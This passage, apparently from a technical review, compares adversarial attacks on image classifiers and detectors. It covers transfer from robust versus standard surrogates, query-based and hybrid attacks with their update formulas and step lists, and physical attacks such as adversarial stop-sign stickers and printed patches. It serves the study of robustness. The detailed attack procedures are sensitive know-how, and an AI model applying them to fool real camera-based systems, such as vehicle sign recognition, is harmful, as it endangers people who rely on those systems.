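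A standard surrogate can evidently work well if it is closely related to the target, because the two networks share many of their fragile patterns. An attacker who does not know the target's design cannot count on finding such a surrogate, which is why Awad and colleagues consider robust surrogates useful in practice. Similarity between networks may also have enlarged the loss that Djilani and colleagues measured, because their only standard target, a ResNet50, is closely related to their WideResNet surrogate. It cannot explain the whole conflict, since standard surrogates also had a 25-point advantage against the 68 standard ImageNet targets in *On the Trade-Off*.

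To explain the broader transfer from robust surrogates, Awad and colleagues looked at which pixels most influenced each model. For a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet121 relied on the head, body and legs, whereas the standard one relied on feather texture and patches of background. This fits the idea that robust models use features that other models share, though a few example images are weak evidence.

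"Robust" also meant something weaker in this study. Awad and colleagues trained their models against perturbations of only 2/255, using a form of adversarial training that saves computation by using each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the weights. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255, the robust surrogates kept between 7% and 14% accuracy. The Ghost variants in the study by Djilani and colleagues kept about half under the harder AutoAttack test. Although the surrogates Awad and colleagues used may be weakly robust by current standards, they are not "slightly robust" in the earlier sense, because a change of 2/255 in every colour value has an l2 norm of about 3, some thirty times the robustness parameter of the best surrogates for targeted attacks on convolutional networks.

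### Transfer and damage to the image

The robust surrogate's advantage at 16/255 was even larger in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. Using plain PGD, Wang and colleagues fooled standard targets 78.5% of the time with a robust Swin-B surrogate and 6.2% of the time with a standard ResNet-50. One target was also a Swin-B, but the gap is just as clear without it. The robust surrogate's success rate was 68.0% against ConvNeXt-B and 71.4% against ViT-B, compared with 8.8% and 3.0% for the standard surrogate.

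Wang and colleagues argue that untargeted success at 16/255 combines genuine transfer with general damage to the image. In genuine transfer, the perturbation follows a direction to which both models are sensitive, whereas general damage can fool many models at once even if they have no weakness in common.

In Wang and colleagues' results, PGD on the standard ResNet-50 had the same perturbation budget but left the other models' answers unchanged about 94% of the time, so a budget of this size does not in itself destroy images. If the robust Swin-B's perturbations damage images, the cause must be their pattern. This is plausible because perturbations made on robust networks can change what people see. The upside-down control that Elsayed and colleagues used with people could help separate damage from transfer, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

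They used stricter tests instead, lowering the perturbation budget to 4/255, running targeted attacks, and pairing standard and robust models of the same architecture. In the classifier tests, they used only images that every compared model classified correctly. At 4/255, untargeted PGD from the standard ResNet-50 succeeded against other standard models 2.8% of the time. The best of the seven attacks, an input-transformation method called OPS, had an average success rate of 14.3%, down from 71.9% at 16/255. For targeted attacks at 4/255, OPS averaged 0.3%, although it reached the target class on the surrogate for 95.0% of the images.

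A smaller perturbation should reduce genuine transfer as well as damage to the image, because it moves the image less far along any direction that two models share. The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% therefore does not show how much of the higher figure came from damage. The targeted results are more informative, because damage alone rarely makes a model predict a chosen class. Targeted OPS averages 11.7% at 16/255, which suggests that most of the attack's untargeted success did not require the two models to respond to the perturbation in the same way.

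Using only images that every model classifies correctly keeps ordinary mistakes from being counted as successful attacks, but these images are probably easier than average to classify and harder to push into another class. This may be one reason Wang and colleagues report lower success rates than Djilani and colleagues at the same budget.

### Same architecture, different training

The studies might conflict over standard targets because their surrogates and targets often differ in architecture as well as training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a standard and a robust ResNet-50 at 4/255. PGD examples made on the standard model fooled the robust one 0.4% of the time, and those made on the robust model fooled the standard one 5.6% of the time. Six other attacks succeeded 0.6% to 2.2% of the time from standard to robust and 1.4% to 6.4% of the time from robust to standard. A shared architecture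 is therefore not enough for transfer when the training differs.

The two failures have different causes. PGD succeeded every time on the standard ResNet-50, but its perturbations relied on patterns that the robust network did not use. On the robust ResNet-50, PGD succeeded only 32.2% of the time, so for most images the attacker had no working adversarial example to transfer.

The test shows that architecture alone does not produce transfer, but architecture may still matter. Among the standard models that Awad and colleagues tested, a surrogate closely related to its target was often the best choice.

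### How much robust classifiers share

Wang and colleagues conclude that breaking one robust model may expose others trained with the same goal, but their raw success rates for classifiers at 4/255 are modest. They attacked robust versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B and tested each set of examples on the other three models. Average success was 5.8% with PGD and 5.9% with OPS, close to the 3 to 4 points of additional error that defended surrogates caused in *On the Trade-Off*.

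Part of the reason is that robust targets are hard to fool even with full access, so Wang and colleagues also divide the transfer rate by the target's white-box rate. PGD examples made on the robust Swin-B fooled the robust ViT-B 13.6% of the time, while PGD on the ViT-B itself succeeded 42.0% of the time, which gives a normalised rate of 32%. With the standard ResNet-50 as surrogate and the robust one as target, the normalised rate is 0.4/32.2, or about 1%. The normalised rate helps judge how much of a target's weakness a surrogate reveals, but the raw rate is a better guide to the risk for someone who runs the target.

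They take the near-tie between PGD and OPS as evidence that adversarial examples transfer between robust classifiers because the models are similar, and that no specialised attack is needed. But the design of OPS may still have helped, because it transferred about as well as PGD despite fooling its own robust surrogates much less often (4.4% to 17.4% of the time, compared with 14.2% to 42.0%). At 16/255, where both attacks usually fooled the surrogate, OPS transferred between robust classifiers 48.5% of the time and PGD 37.2%.

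### Adversarial sensitivity maps

To check whether robust models really are sensitive to the same parts of an image, Wang and colleagues devised adversarial sensitivity maps. For a classifier, they calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value and reduce it to one of three labels:

- 0 if the gradient is no larger than 10⁻⁵ in either direction;
- +1 if it is larger and positive;
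- −1 if it is larger and negative.

They then take the cosine of the angle between two models' maps for the same image and average it over 100 images. For example, the maps (1, 0, −1, 1) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have a dot product of 2 and lengths of √3 and √2, so the cosine is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

Unlike ordinary gradient similarity, this measure discards the size of each gradient. Wang and colleagues prefer it because robust models have gradients near zero over much of the image, and the tiny values there are of little use to an attacker. In their results, similarity was close to zero between two standard classifiers and between a standard and a robust one, but positive between all the robust ones. Normalised transfer at 4/255 followed the same pattern. The maps of robust models also concentrated on the main object, while those of standard models looked like noise. They found a similar pattern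 in vision-language models with robust image encoders.

The maps describe well how robust models resemble one another, but in general they are poor predictors of transfer. The maps of standard classifiers had almost no similarity, yet OPS examples made on one classifier fooled the others 71.9% of the time at 16/255. A strong attack can evidently find directions that the gradients at the original image do not reveal. The fixed threshold also affects models unequally, since it removes more of the map from a model with smaller gradients.

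### Purification defences

*Shared Vulnerabilities* reports its most striking number for a different defence, purification, which alters an incoming image to remove any perturbation before the classifier sees it. Some purifiers use simple filters or JPEG compression, and others use a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then reconstructs it.

Wang and colleagues made untargeted adversarial examples at 4/255 on a diffusion purifier followed by a standard ResNet-50, then tested them on eight other purifiers. Success ranged from 58.0% to 96.2% across the eight. The average, which also includes a test with no purifier, was 80.4%.

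This figure is not comparable to the 5.8% for robust classifiers, because every purifier fed its output to the same ResNet-50 that the attacker had used. In effect, the attacker lacked only the purifier. The experiment measures how well an attack survives a change of purifier, and a system with its own private classifier could be much harder to fool. Purification also caused some errors by itself. With the simplest filter, the classifier got 13% of the images wrong before any attack.

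Wang and colleagues reply that sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer. Examples made through that simple filter succeeded only 7.4% of the time against DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, compared with 63.6% for examples made through their diffusion surrogate. The choice of surrogate purifier clearly matters, but these results don't measure how often the examples would work on another classifier.

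Wang and colleagues' sensitivity maps are also harder to interpret for purifiers than for classifiers. Since many purifiers have no usable gradients, they add random noise five times and record how the output changes at each point. They label a point 0 if the output hardly changes, −1 if it changes in the same direction regardless of the direction of the noise, and +1 if it still varies with the noise. They consider only the +1 points open to attack, but their measure of similarity between maps also counts agreement on −1 points. Part of the similarity between purifiers may therefore reflect what they suppress in common.

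### Why the findings differ

Against robust targets, a standard surrogate is consistently a poor choice at either budget, and raising the budget helps only a little. In a separate test by Djilani and colleagues, a standard WideResNet50-2 surrogate's average success against an adversarially trained ResNet50 rose from 1.8% at 4/255 to 12.8% at 16/255. That is close to the 16 points that Awad and colleagues measured at the larger budget.

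With standard targets, which surrogate is better seems to depend on the budget. At 4/255, an attack on a strongly robust surrogate often fails on the surrogate itself. In Wang and colleagues' study, PGD fooled the four robust classifiers 14.2% to 42.0% of the time at that budget, and 63.0% to 95.2% of the time at 16/255. This fits Crawford and colleagues' estimate that altering a robust network's features takes a change of about 13/255 per colour value, which only the larger budget allows.

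None of the published comparisons covered here varies only the budget, so this explanation remains an inference. The studies at 16/255 also used other attacks and architectures, and Awad and colleagues used less robust surrogates. A weakly robust surrogate is easier to fool, and its gradients should remain closer to those of standard models, so it might have beaten a standard surrogate at a smaller budget too. Wang and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They found only weak transfer from robust to standard classifiers at 4/255, but the robust Swin-B reached 78.5% at 16/255.

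A robust surrogate's advantage at 16/255 also depends on the attack, and is smaller with a good transfer method than with plain PGD. With PGD, a standard ResNet-50 looked almost useless against other architectures, but with OPS it came within seven points of the robust Swin-B's average.

Differences in measurement can reverse a comparison. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, reports that I-FGSM examples from a standard ResNet-50 succeeded 39.7% of the time against an adversarially trained model and 36.5% of the time against a standard VGG-16. By that measure, the defended model would be the slightly easier target.

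These rates, however, include the target's errors on clean images. Awad and colleagues' robust targets misclassified 36% of clean images, and a similar error rate could account for most of the 39.7%. Adding momentum raised the success rate by 21 points against VGG-16 but by less than one point against the adversarially trained model, which supports this explanation.

### Combinations tested on ImageNet

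The table below gives the untargeted results for classifiers. Each study measures success differently, so the figures are best compared within a column. The figures from Djilani and colleagues are averages over nine transfer attacks, with the WideResNet50-2 surrogate and ResNet50 targets at 8/255 and 16/255. The figures from *On the Trade-Off* are additional errors, and those from Awad and colleagues are points of accuracy lost. The figures from Wang and colleagues are for PGD, and at 4/255 their figures for transfer between standard and robust models come from the ResNet-50 pair alone.

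A dash means the study has no such result, and a row of dashes means none of the four studies tested that combination. Springer and colleagues did test slightly robust surrogates on ImageNet at 16/255, but with targeted adversarial examples. Of the four studies in the table, only Wang and colleagues' includes targeted transfer between classifiers, and only from a standard surrogate to standard targets.

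| Surrogate and target | Budget | Djilani and colleagues | *On the Trade-Off* | Awad and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to standard | 4/255 | 54.4% | 33.2 points | – | 2.8% |
| Standard to standard | 8/255 | 78.8% | – | – | – |
| Standard to standard | 16/255 | 91.3% | – | 45 points | 6.2% |
| Standard to robust | 4/255 | 1.3% | 1.7 points | – | 0.4% |
| Standard to robust | 8/255 | 4.0% | – | – | – |
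| Standard to robust | 16/255 | 12.8% | – | 16 points | – |
| Robust to standard | 4/255 | 20.9% | 5.4 to 8.2 points | – | 5.6% |
| Robust to standard | 8/255 | – | – | – | – |
| Robust to standard | 16/255 | – | – | 52 points | 78.5% |
| Robust to robust | 4/255 | 7.7% | 3.4 to 4.4 points | – | 5.8% |
| Robust to robust | 8/255 | – | – | – | – |
| Robust to robust | 16/255 | – | – | 51 points | 37.2% |
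| Slightly robust to standard | Any | – | – | – | – |
| Slightly robust to robust | Any | – | – | – | – |

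## How query-based attacks differ

If a surrogate's gradients point in the wrong direction, a transfer attack fails and the attacker cannot correct it. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin attribute the low success of transfer attacks to this lack of an adjustment step. In a query-based attack, the attacker can use the target's responses to make adjustments.

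Query feedback can greatly increase an attack's success rate. In *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues attacked five standard ImageNet classifiers with an l2 budget of 16.37, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 8/255. A strong transfer attack from a standard ResNet-152 fooled the classifiers on 44% to 69% of images. Square Attack, which uses queries but no surrogate, succeeded on 95% to 100%, but it needed an average of 142 to 670 queries per image.

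### Score-based attacks

A score-based attack uses the probabilities that the target model assigns to its classes. From these, the attacker can calculate a loss L and see whether a small change to the input has lowered the probability of the correct class, even if the predicted label stays the same.

ZOO (zeroth order optimisation) estimates the gradient of this loss one colour value at a time. It raises value i by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

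∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [ L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h,

where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Each value takes two queries. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a complete gradient would take 536,406 queries.

NES (natural evolution strategies) changes all the values at once. It adds b random patterns uₖ to the image, each scaled by σ, and averages the patterns after weighting each by the loss it produced:

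gradient ≈ (1/bσ) × Σ L(x + σuₖ) uₖ.

Patterns that raise the loss get more weight, so the average tends to point towards the true gradient. The estimate is rough, but it takes only b queries.

Other attacks search at random without estimating a gradient. SimBA picks a direction from a fixed set, tries a small step forwards and then backwards, and keeps a step that helps. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of pixels by the full perturbation budget and keeps each change that improves the loss. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested both attacks and NES against Inception-V3. NES averaged 1,726 queries with a success rate of 88.2%, SimBA averaged 875 with 97.8%, and Square Attack averaged 352 with 99.4%. The averages leave out failed images, so they understate how many queries NES used.

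### Decision-based attacks

If the target model returns only a label, an attacker learns nothing from most small changes to an image, because the label does not change. Decision-based attacks therefore start from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise, and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Boundary Attack takes small random steps and rejects any that restore the correct label.

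HopSkipJump gets more from each label by working at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can alter the answer. It repeats three steps:

1. Add small random patterns to the current image and query the target with each version. Average the patterns, counting those that keep the image misclassified as positive and the others as negative. The average points roughly away from the correct class.
2. Move the image in that direction.
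3. Search along the straight line back to the original image for the point where the label changes, and start the next round there.

A decision-based attack starts with a misclassified image and uses its queries to bring it closer to the original image. It succeeds if the misclassified image comes within the perturbation budget before the queries run out. Park and colleagues set the budget at a tenth of the original image's l2 norm. Against a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded on 1.2% of images after 100 queries, 33.2% after 500 and 60.5% after 1,000. The Boundary Attack reached only 4.5% after 1,000.

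### What determines the number of queries

Larger images usually take more queries because there are more directions to search. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 60.5% and 85.6% of images against two CIFAR-10 classifiers, but on only 40.8% and 24.6% against two ImageNet classifiers, whose images had 49 times as many colour values.

Factors other than input size also affect how many queries an attack needs. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, found that NES needed an average of 4,380 queries against one MNIST network but only 872 to 1,255 against four ImageNet classifiers. The MNIST attack needed more queries even though an MNIST digit has just 784 values and its perturbation budget was more than six times as large. Evidently, fewer small changes work on some tasks than on others.

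The number of queries also depends on the perturbation budget and the aim of the attack. The table shows Huang and Zhang's average query counts against a standard DenseNet121 on ImageNet. The targeted attack tried to make the model classify images as a tench, a kind of fish. Trans-NES starts NES from a perturbation made on surrogates, and TREMBA is Huang and Zhang's own method, which also uses surrogates.

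| Attack | Untargeted, about 13/255 | Untargeted, about 8/255 | Targeted, about 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 840 | 1,235 | 12,538 |
| Trans-NES | 235 | 838 | 8,627 |
| TREMBA | 19 | 172 | 1,124 |

Targeting a single class took six to eleven times as many queries. The larger query budget helped the two surrogate-based attacks most, probably because their first guess then needed less correction.

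### Comparison with transfer

The table compares a transfer attack with a pure query-based attack, meaning one that uses no surrogate.

| | Transfer attack | Pure query-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | Weights and gradients of surrogates | Scores or labels from the target |
| Contacts with the target | One, with the finished image | Often hundreds or thousands per image |
| Dependence on resemblance between models | Strong | None |
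| Visibility to the operator | A single request | A long series of similar requests |
| Response to failure | None while the image is being made | Each answer guides the next change |

Robust training of a surrogate can determine whether a transfer attack succeeds, but it has no effect on a pure query-based attack, which uses no surrogate. A transfer attacker may learn from the target's final answer that the attack has failed, but using that answer to improve the image would make the attack query-based.

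Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) note in *How stealthy is stealthy?* that repeated queries cost money on a paid service and form patterns that an operator can detect. The finished image can also reveal an attack. They trained a simple classifier to recognise adversarial images by their spatial frequencies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 on images from Square Attack but 0.63 on those from SimBA.

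### Query-based attacks on robust targets

Adversarial training of the target weakens query-based attacks. With 1,000 queries and the same perturbation budget, Park and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's success rate fell from 60.5% against a standard ResNet-18 to 22.1% against an adversarially trained one. For MobileNet-V2, it fell from 85.6% to 27.6%.

The figures for Square Attack are harder to interpret because they may come from different test settings. Djilani and colleagues report that its success rate dropped from 79% against a standard ResNet50 to 16% against a robust one. The 16% was measured at a perturbation budget of 4/255 with 1,000 queries. Elsewhere they mention a 79% success rate at 16/255 with twice as many queries. If this is the same 79% result, the drop reflects the smaller budget and fewer queries as well as adversarial training.

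At the same perturbation budget of 4/255, Square Attack changed the robust Swin-L's prediction on 8.65% of images, and SignFlip, a decision-based attack, did so on 1.65%. The best transfer attack from a robust surrogate reached 8.95% without any queries, so a suitable surrogate worked about as well as 1,000 queries of Square Attack. Against the robust ResNet18, Square Attack succeeded on 20.6% of images, compared with 14.4% for the best transfer attack. White-box AutoAttack was far more successful than either approach, at 26.0% against Swin-L and 50.5% against ResNet18.

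Results on older defended models can be misleading. Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded 98.5% of the time against an adversarially trained Inception-V3, after an average of 388 queries, almost the same as against the standard version. But that model was trained on single-step attacks, an early form of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues had found gave no protection against PGD on CIFAR-10.

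### Combining surrogates with queries

Hybrid attacks use surrogate models to guide the attack and refine it using the target's responses to queries. Some, like Trans-NES, start from a transferred perturbation. Others, like Subspace Attack and P-RGF, use surrogate gradients to narrow the search to promising directions (*BlackboxBench*, 2023).

Yang, Jiang and colleagues added surrogate-based steps to SimBA one at a time and counted the queries needed against Inception-V3. Using a surrogate's gradients to guide the choice of pixels reduced the average from 875 to 725. Alternating these steps with a transfer attack reduced it to 296, and retraining the surrogate during the attack to match the target's outputs reduced it to 244. Reusing the retrained surrogate on new images reduced their average from 183 queries to 151. But the full hybrid did not always need fewer queries than the best pure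 query-based attack. Against VGG-16, it needed 146 queries, while Square Attack needed 142.

TREMBA uses surrogates to learn what effective perturbations look like. Huang and Zhang train an encoder to compress an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder to turn that list into a perturbation that fools the surrogates. The attacker then runs NES on the list instead of the pixels. In the ImageNet version, the list has 1,568 numbers, about a hundredth of the number of colour values in the image. The resulting perturbations contain recognisable parts of the target class, such as fish scales for a tench, which may explain why they also affect other models. However, the attacker must train a separate network for each target class.

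BASES, introduced in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022), reduces the search even further, to one weight for each surrogate in an ensemble. With twenty surrogates, it searches over only twenty numbers. For each set of weights, it makes a perturbation that minimises the weighted sum of the attacker's losses. The first query uses equal weights. If it fails, BASES raises and lowers one surrogate's weight, makes a new image for each setting, and keeps the setting whose image works better on the target.

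With perturbations of up to 16/255, targeted BASES attacks succeeded on 95.9% of images against VGG-19, 99.4% against DenseNet-121 and 99.7% against ResNeXt-50, using an average of 3.0, 1.8 and 1.8 queries respectively. Much of this success was ordinary transfer. In a smaller test on VGG-19, the first query, which uses no feedback, succeeded on 54% of images, and further queries raised the rate to 96%. The surrogates were also closely related to the targets, and included two other VGG networks, two other DenseNets and a larger ResNeXt.

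Results from a label-only version of BASES show how much the surrogates' resemblance to the target matters. The attack uses VGG-19 as a stand-in target to produce a series of perturbations, then tries them in order on the real target until one works. Only one of its twenty surrogates was a transformer. Success approached 100% against five convolutional networks, but against ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer, it rose from 18% on the first try to only 63%.

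Park and colleagues' method, SQBA, is a hybrid attack that sees only the target's predicted labels and uses them to adjust as it runs. It follows a surrogate's gradients while they bring the adversarial image closer to the original, then switches to HopSkipJump's random estimates. Against VGG-16 on ImageNet, SQBA succeeded on 65.5% of images after 100 queries, compared with 2.2% for HopSkipJump. After 1,000 queries, the success rates were 80.9% and 40.8%, so the surrogate helped more when fewer queries were used.

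### Hybrids with robust surrogates

Hybrid attacks start from a surrogate, so they can lose most of their advantage over purely query-based attacks when the surrogate is a poor match for the target. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-18, SQBA with a standard surrogate succeeded on 22.5% of images after 1,000 queries, barely more than the 22.1% for HopSkipJump, which uses no surrogate.

Djilani and colleagues tested both kinds of surrogate in BASES and TREMBA. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images on which each untargeted attack changed the target's answer at 4/255.

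| Attack | Target | Standard surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASES | Standard ResNet50 | 81.08 | 17.94 |
| BASES | Robust ResNet18 | 2.36 | 11.95 |
| BASES | Robust Swin-L | 1.26 | 12.55 |
| TREMBA | Standard ResNet50 | 89.56 | 67.54 |
| TREMBA | Robust ResNet18 | 4.06 | 10.58 |
| TREMBA | Robust Swin-L | 1.25 | 4.40 |

Robust surrogates made BASES about ten times as successful against Swin-L and gave it the highest success rate of any black-box attack tested on that model. Most of the gain probably came from the surrogates rather than the queries, since transfer from a robust surrogate without any queries had already achieved most of it.

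The surrogate ensembles for BASES also differed in size, not just robustness. The standard ensemble had ten models, while the robust one seems to have had only two, a WideResNet and a Swin-B. The smaller ensemble may explain part of the fall against the standard ResNet50, and the Swin-B may have helped against Swin-L, a larger model of the same type. The similarity between the Swin models cannot explain the whole gain on robust targets, because BASES also improved against ResNet18.

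BASES is limited by what its surrogates can produce, so extra queries help little. At 16/255, doubling the queries raised its success against a robust ResNet50 only from 13.8% to 14.1% when the surrogates were standard. TREMBA, which searches a much larger space, improved from 32.7% to 37.8%. The larger search space may also explain why TREMBA remained fairly effective against the standard ResNet50 with robust surrogates, although Djilani and colleagues attribute this to its training phase.

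Huang and Zhang had already used a robust surrogate against a robust target in 2019. With a perturbation limit of about 8/255, their attack, TREMBA, fooled a defended ImageNet classifier on 49.6% of images, compared with 29.7% for NES, and used less than a quarter of the queries. They did not repeat the test with a standard surrogate, so the improvement may not be due to the surrogate's robustness.

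### A guarantee of success

None of these attacks guarantees an adversarial example. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, propose one that must succeed within a fixed number of rounds if certain assumptions hold. They want a way to prove that a model is not robust, for example when checking it against future regulations. The attack can work with labels alone:

1. Query the target with the original image and 299 similar ones, and train a surrogate on its answers.
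2. Find an adversarial example for the surrogate within an l∞ distance δ of the original.
3. Show it to the target, and stop if the target gives the same wrong label as the surrogate.
4. Otherwise, add the failed image to the training set with the target's label, retrain the surrogate, and limit the next search to a smaller region around the failed image. Then return to step 2.

A number t below 1 controls how fast the region shrinks. The attack needs at most N rounds, where N is the smallest number that satisfies

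t^N ≤ ε / (γδ).

Here γ limits how fast the surrogate's scores can change as the image changes. On every training image, the surrogate must score the target's label at least 2ε above any other.

The bound makes sense because the last region is so small that no score can change by more than ε inside it. The surrogate therefore gives every image in the region the target's label for the failed image at its centre. If an attack on the surrogate still finds a wrong label there, the target's label for the failed image must have been wrong too.

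The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round. If the target correctly classifies every image within δ, no adversarial example exists, so the retrained surrogate will eventually resist attack too and the assumption will fail. Chistyakova and Pautov argue that a suitable surrogate can meet their assumptions and that an attacker can check them in practice, but they list relaxing the assumption of success in every round as future work.

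The number of rounds can also be large. Their experiments used t = 0.99 and δ = 0.125. With γ = 10 and ε = 0.1, values chosen here only for illustration, the bound would be 252 rounds, each with a newly trained surrogate.

In tests on 100 ImageNet images, the attack succeeded every time against a standard ResNet-50 and a standard ViT-B. It used about 490 queries per image, 300 of them for the first training set. After the first success, it used some of the rest to look for closer adversarial examples. HopSkipJump also succeeded every time with about 500 queries, so the attack's practical advantage was a smaller perturbation. Using only labels, it produced an average l∞ distance of 0.153 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.361 for HopSkipJump.

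Even 0.153 is about 39/255, more than twice the largest budget in most transfer studies. It also exceeds the stated δ of 0.125, so at least some of the examples lay outside the region the guarantee covers. Chistyakova and Pautov did not test adversarially trained targets, for which the main assumption is most likely to fail.

### Queries in the physical world

Query-based attacks are much harder to use on a system that takes its input from a camera. Each query requires the attacker to make an object carrying the new perturbation, film it and record the system's output. Square Attack averaged 352 queries against Inception-V3, so fooling the model once would take an average of 352 objects, and even BASES, which needed three queries on VGG-19, would require three.

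Physical queries also give less reliable results than digital ones. Lighting, distance and camera angle change the scores from one recording to the next, which can hide the small differences that a score-based attack relies on. Filming each object several times would reduce this noise but make every query take longer. An attacker can therefore make only a few corrections using physical tests and has to do most of the optimization on surrogates.

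## From digital perturbations to physical objects

In a digital test, the target model receives the exact pixel values that the attack computed. A model in a car, phone or security camera receives a new photograph of the scene, so the attacker must put the perturbation on a real object and rely on the camera to record it. Physical queries are slow and unreliable, so the attacker usually has to do without them. The perturbation must then generalise both from the surrogate to the target model and from the computer file to the many pictures a camera might take.

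### From the file to the camera

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe four obstacles to an attack on a road sign:

- The camera's distance and angle change as a car approaches, and the light and weather vary.
- The attacker can alter the sign but not its background, whereas most digital attacks alter the whole image.
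- A camera may not register a very faint change.
- Printers cannot produce every colour, and they reproduce others inaccurately.

The camera adds noise, and the device may compress the picture before the model receives it. A vehicle's camera captures each object in many successive frames, so fooling the model in one frame may achieve nothing.

The combined distortion is large. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compares two digital adversarial patches with camera recordings of the same patches applied as stickers. More than 99% of the pixels differed, by up to 221/255, whereas most transfer studies limit perturbations to 16/255 or less. Much of the difference may be a general shift in colour or brightness, which affects perturbations less than blur does, but a perturbation of only a few intensity levels could easily disappear.

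Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured how often this happens. They made adversarial examples for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, printed them and photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light. They then gave the cropped photographs to the same classifier. The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial examples that the classifier labelled correctly after they were printed and photographed. The third attack targets the class the model considers least likely.

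| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 61.1 | 46.7 | 33.3 | 12.5 |
| Iterative | 71.7 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 40.4 |
| Iterative, least likely class | 82.1 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 72.2 |

Each figure comes from at most 102 images, so small differences mean little. Larger perturbations generally survived better, and perturbations from the single-step attack survived better than those from the iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues think this is because iterative attacks produce finer patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily.

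Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test at 16/255 using only adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with at least 80% confidence. The share that failed after printing fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for the single-step attack but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the iterative one. High confidence on the digital image may have come from details too delicate to survive printing. The same kind of overfitting limits transfer between models, where a single-step attack can also do better than an iterative one.

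To find out which distortions matter, they applied several separately to the digital images. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the single-step and ordinary iterative examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more examples, including up to 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

Ordinary attacks did worse in a smaller experiment in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). The researchers printed and photographed six images at budgets of 2/255 to 16/255, and the distortions from printing destroyed the perturbations made by the single-step method and PGD. The attacks worked much better when the researchers calculated the loss from the model's predictions on the photographs, and in many cases the model then got every photograph wrong. These new perturbations did poorly as digital files. Even a faint perturbation can therefore survive printing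 if the attacker can fit it to the printer and camera, but an attacker who cannot test the target's camera lacks that feedback.

### Averaging over expected conditions

Most later physical attacks try to anticipate the distortions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard method, called expectation over transformation. Instead of optimising one fixed image, the attack optimises the average result over a range of simulated conditions:

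maximise over x′ the average over t of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Here x is the original and x′ is the altered version. Each t is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a rotation, a change in lighting or added camera noise. P is the probability that the model gives the target class, d measures the visible difference, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises it. A pattern that works from only one viewpoint scores poorly on average, so the attack has to find one that works from many.

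For solid objects, t includes rendering a three-dimensional shape from a random viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that Inception-v3 was meant to classify as a rifle, and a baseball that it was meant to classify as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. The classifier gave the target class for 82% of the turtle photographs and the correct class for 2%. For the baseball, it gave the target class for 59% and the correct class for 10%.

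Athalye and colleagues found that making an adversarial example robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. The simulated conditions only approximate the real ones, so a pattern may still fail in circumstances the attacker did not include.

Eykholt and colleagues combined simulated changes with photographs of real signs taken under different conditions. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a classifier label it as a speed limit sign. The attack succeeded in 100% of the images from stationary tests and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

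Neither experiment tested transfer between models, because the attackers had full access to the classifiers they fooled. Eykholt and colleagues also built their own sign classifiers, which received images already cropped to the sign. A driving system must first find the sign in a wider scene, a task called object detection. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the adversarial signs of the time did not fool ordinary detectors. Later attacks did, but the 2017 result showed that an attack that fools a classifier on cropped signs may not fool a detector.

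### Generalising over conditions and models

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) combined both kinds of generalisation in an early attack on ImageNet classifiers. They replaced faint perturbations with a conspicuous patch that covers part of the scene and within which colours may change by any amount. The attack averages over many background images, positions, sizes and rotations, and over several surrogates. In a digital black-box test, they made the patch on four classifiers and tried it on a fifth.

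"Adversarial Patch" reported that fooling an unseen model required a much larger patch than attacking a single image with full access to the model. A printed patch reliably fooled a classifier used to make it, which labeled a banana a "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. Kurakin and colleagues had also fooled a different phone app with several of their printed images, but they presented this as a demonstration and did not measure a success rate.

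*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows that the choice of surrogates still matters for attacks on object detectors. Patterns made on two closely related detectors transferred far worse than those made on two with different designs, and transfer improved as the number of surrogates rose from two to four. Varying the surrogates serves the same purpose as varying the viewing conditions, since both penalise patterns that work in only one case.

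### Why a robust surrogate might help

Perturbations made on robust models tend to be coarser than those made on standard models and look more like parts of real objects. Printing and photography remove fine detail first, so coarser perturbations should survive them better. They may also transfer better between models.

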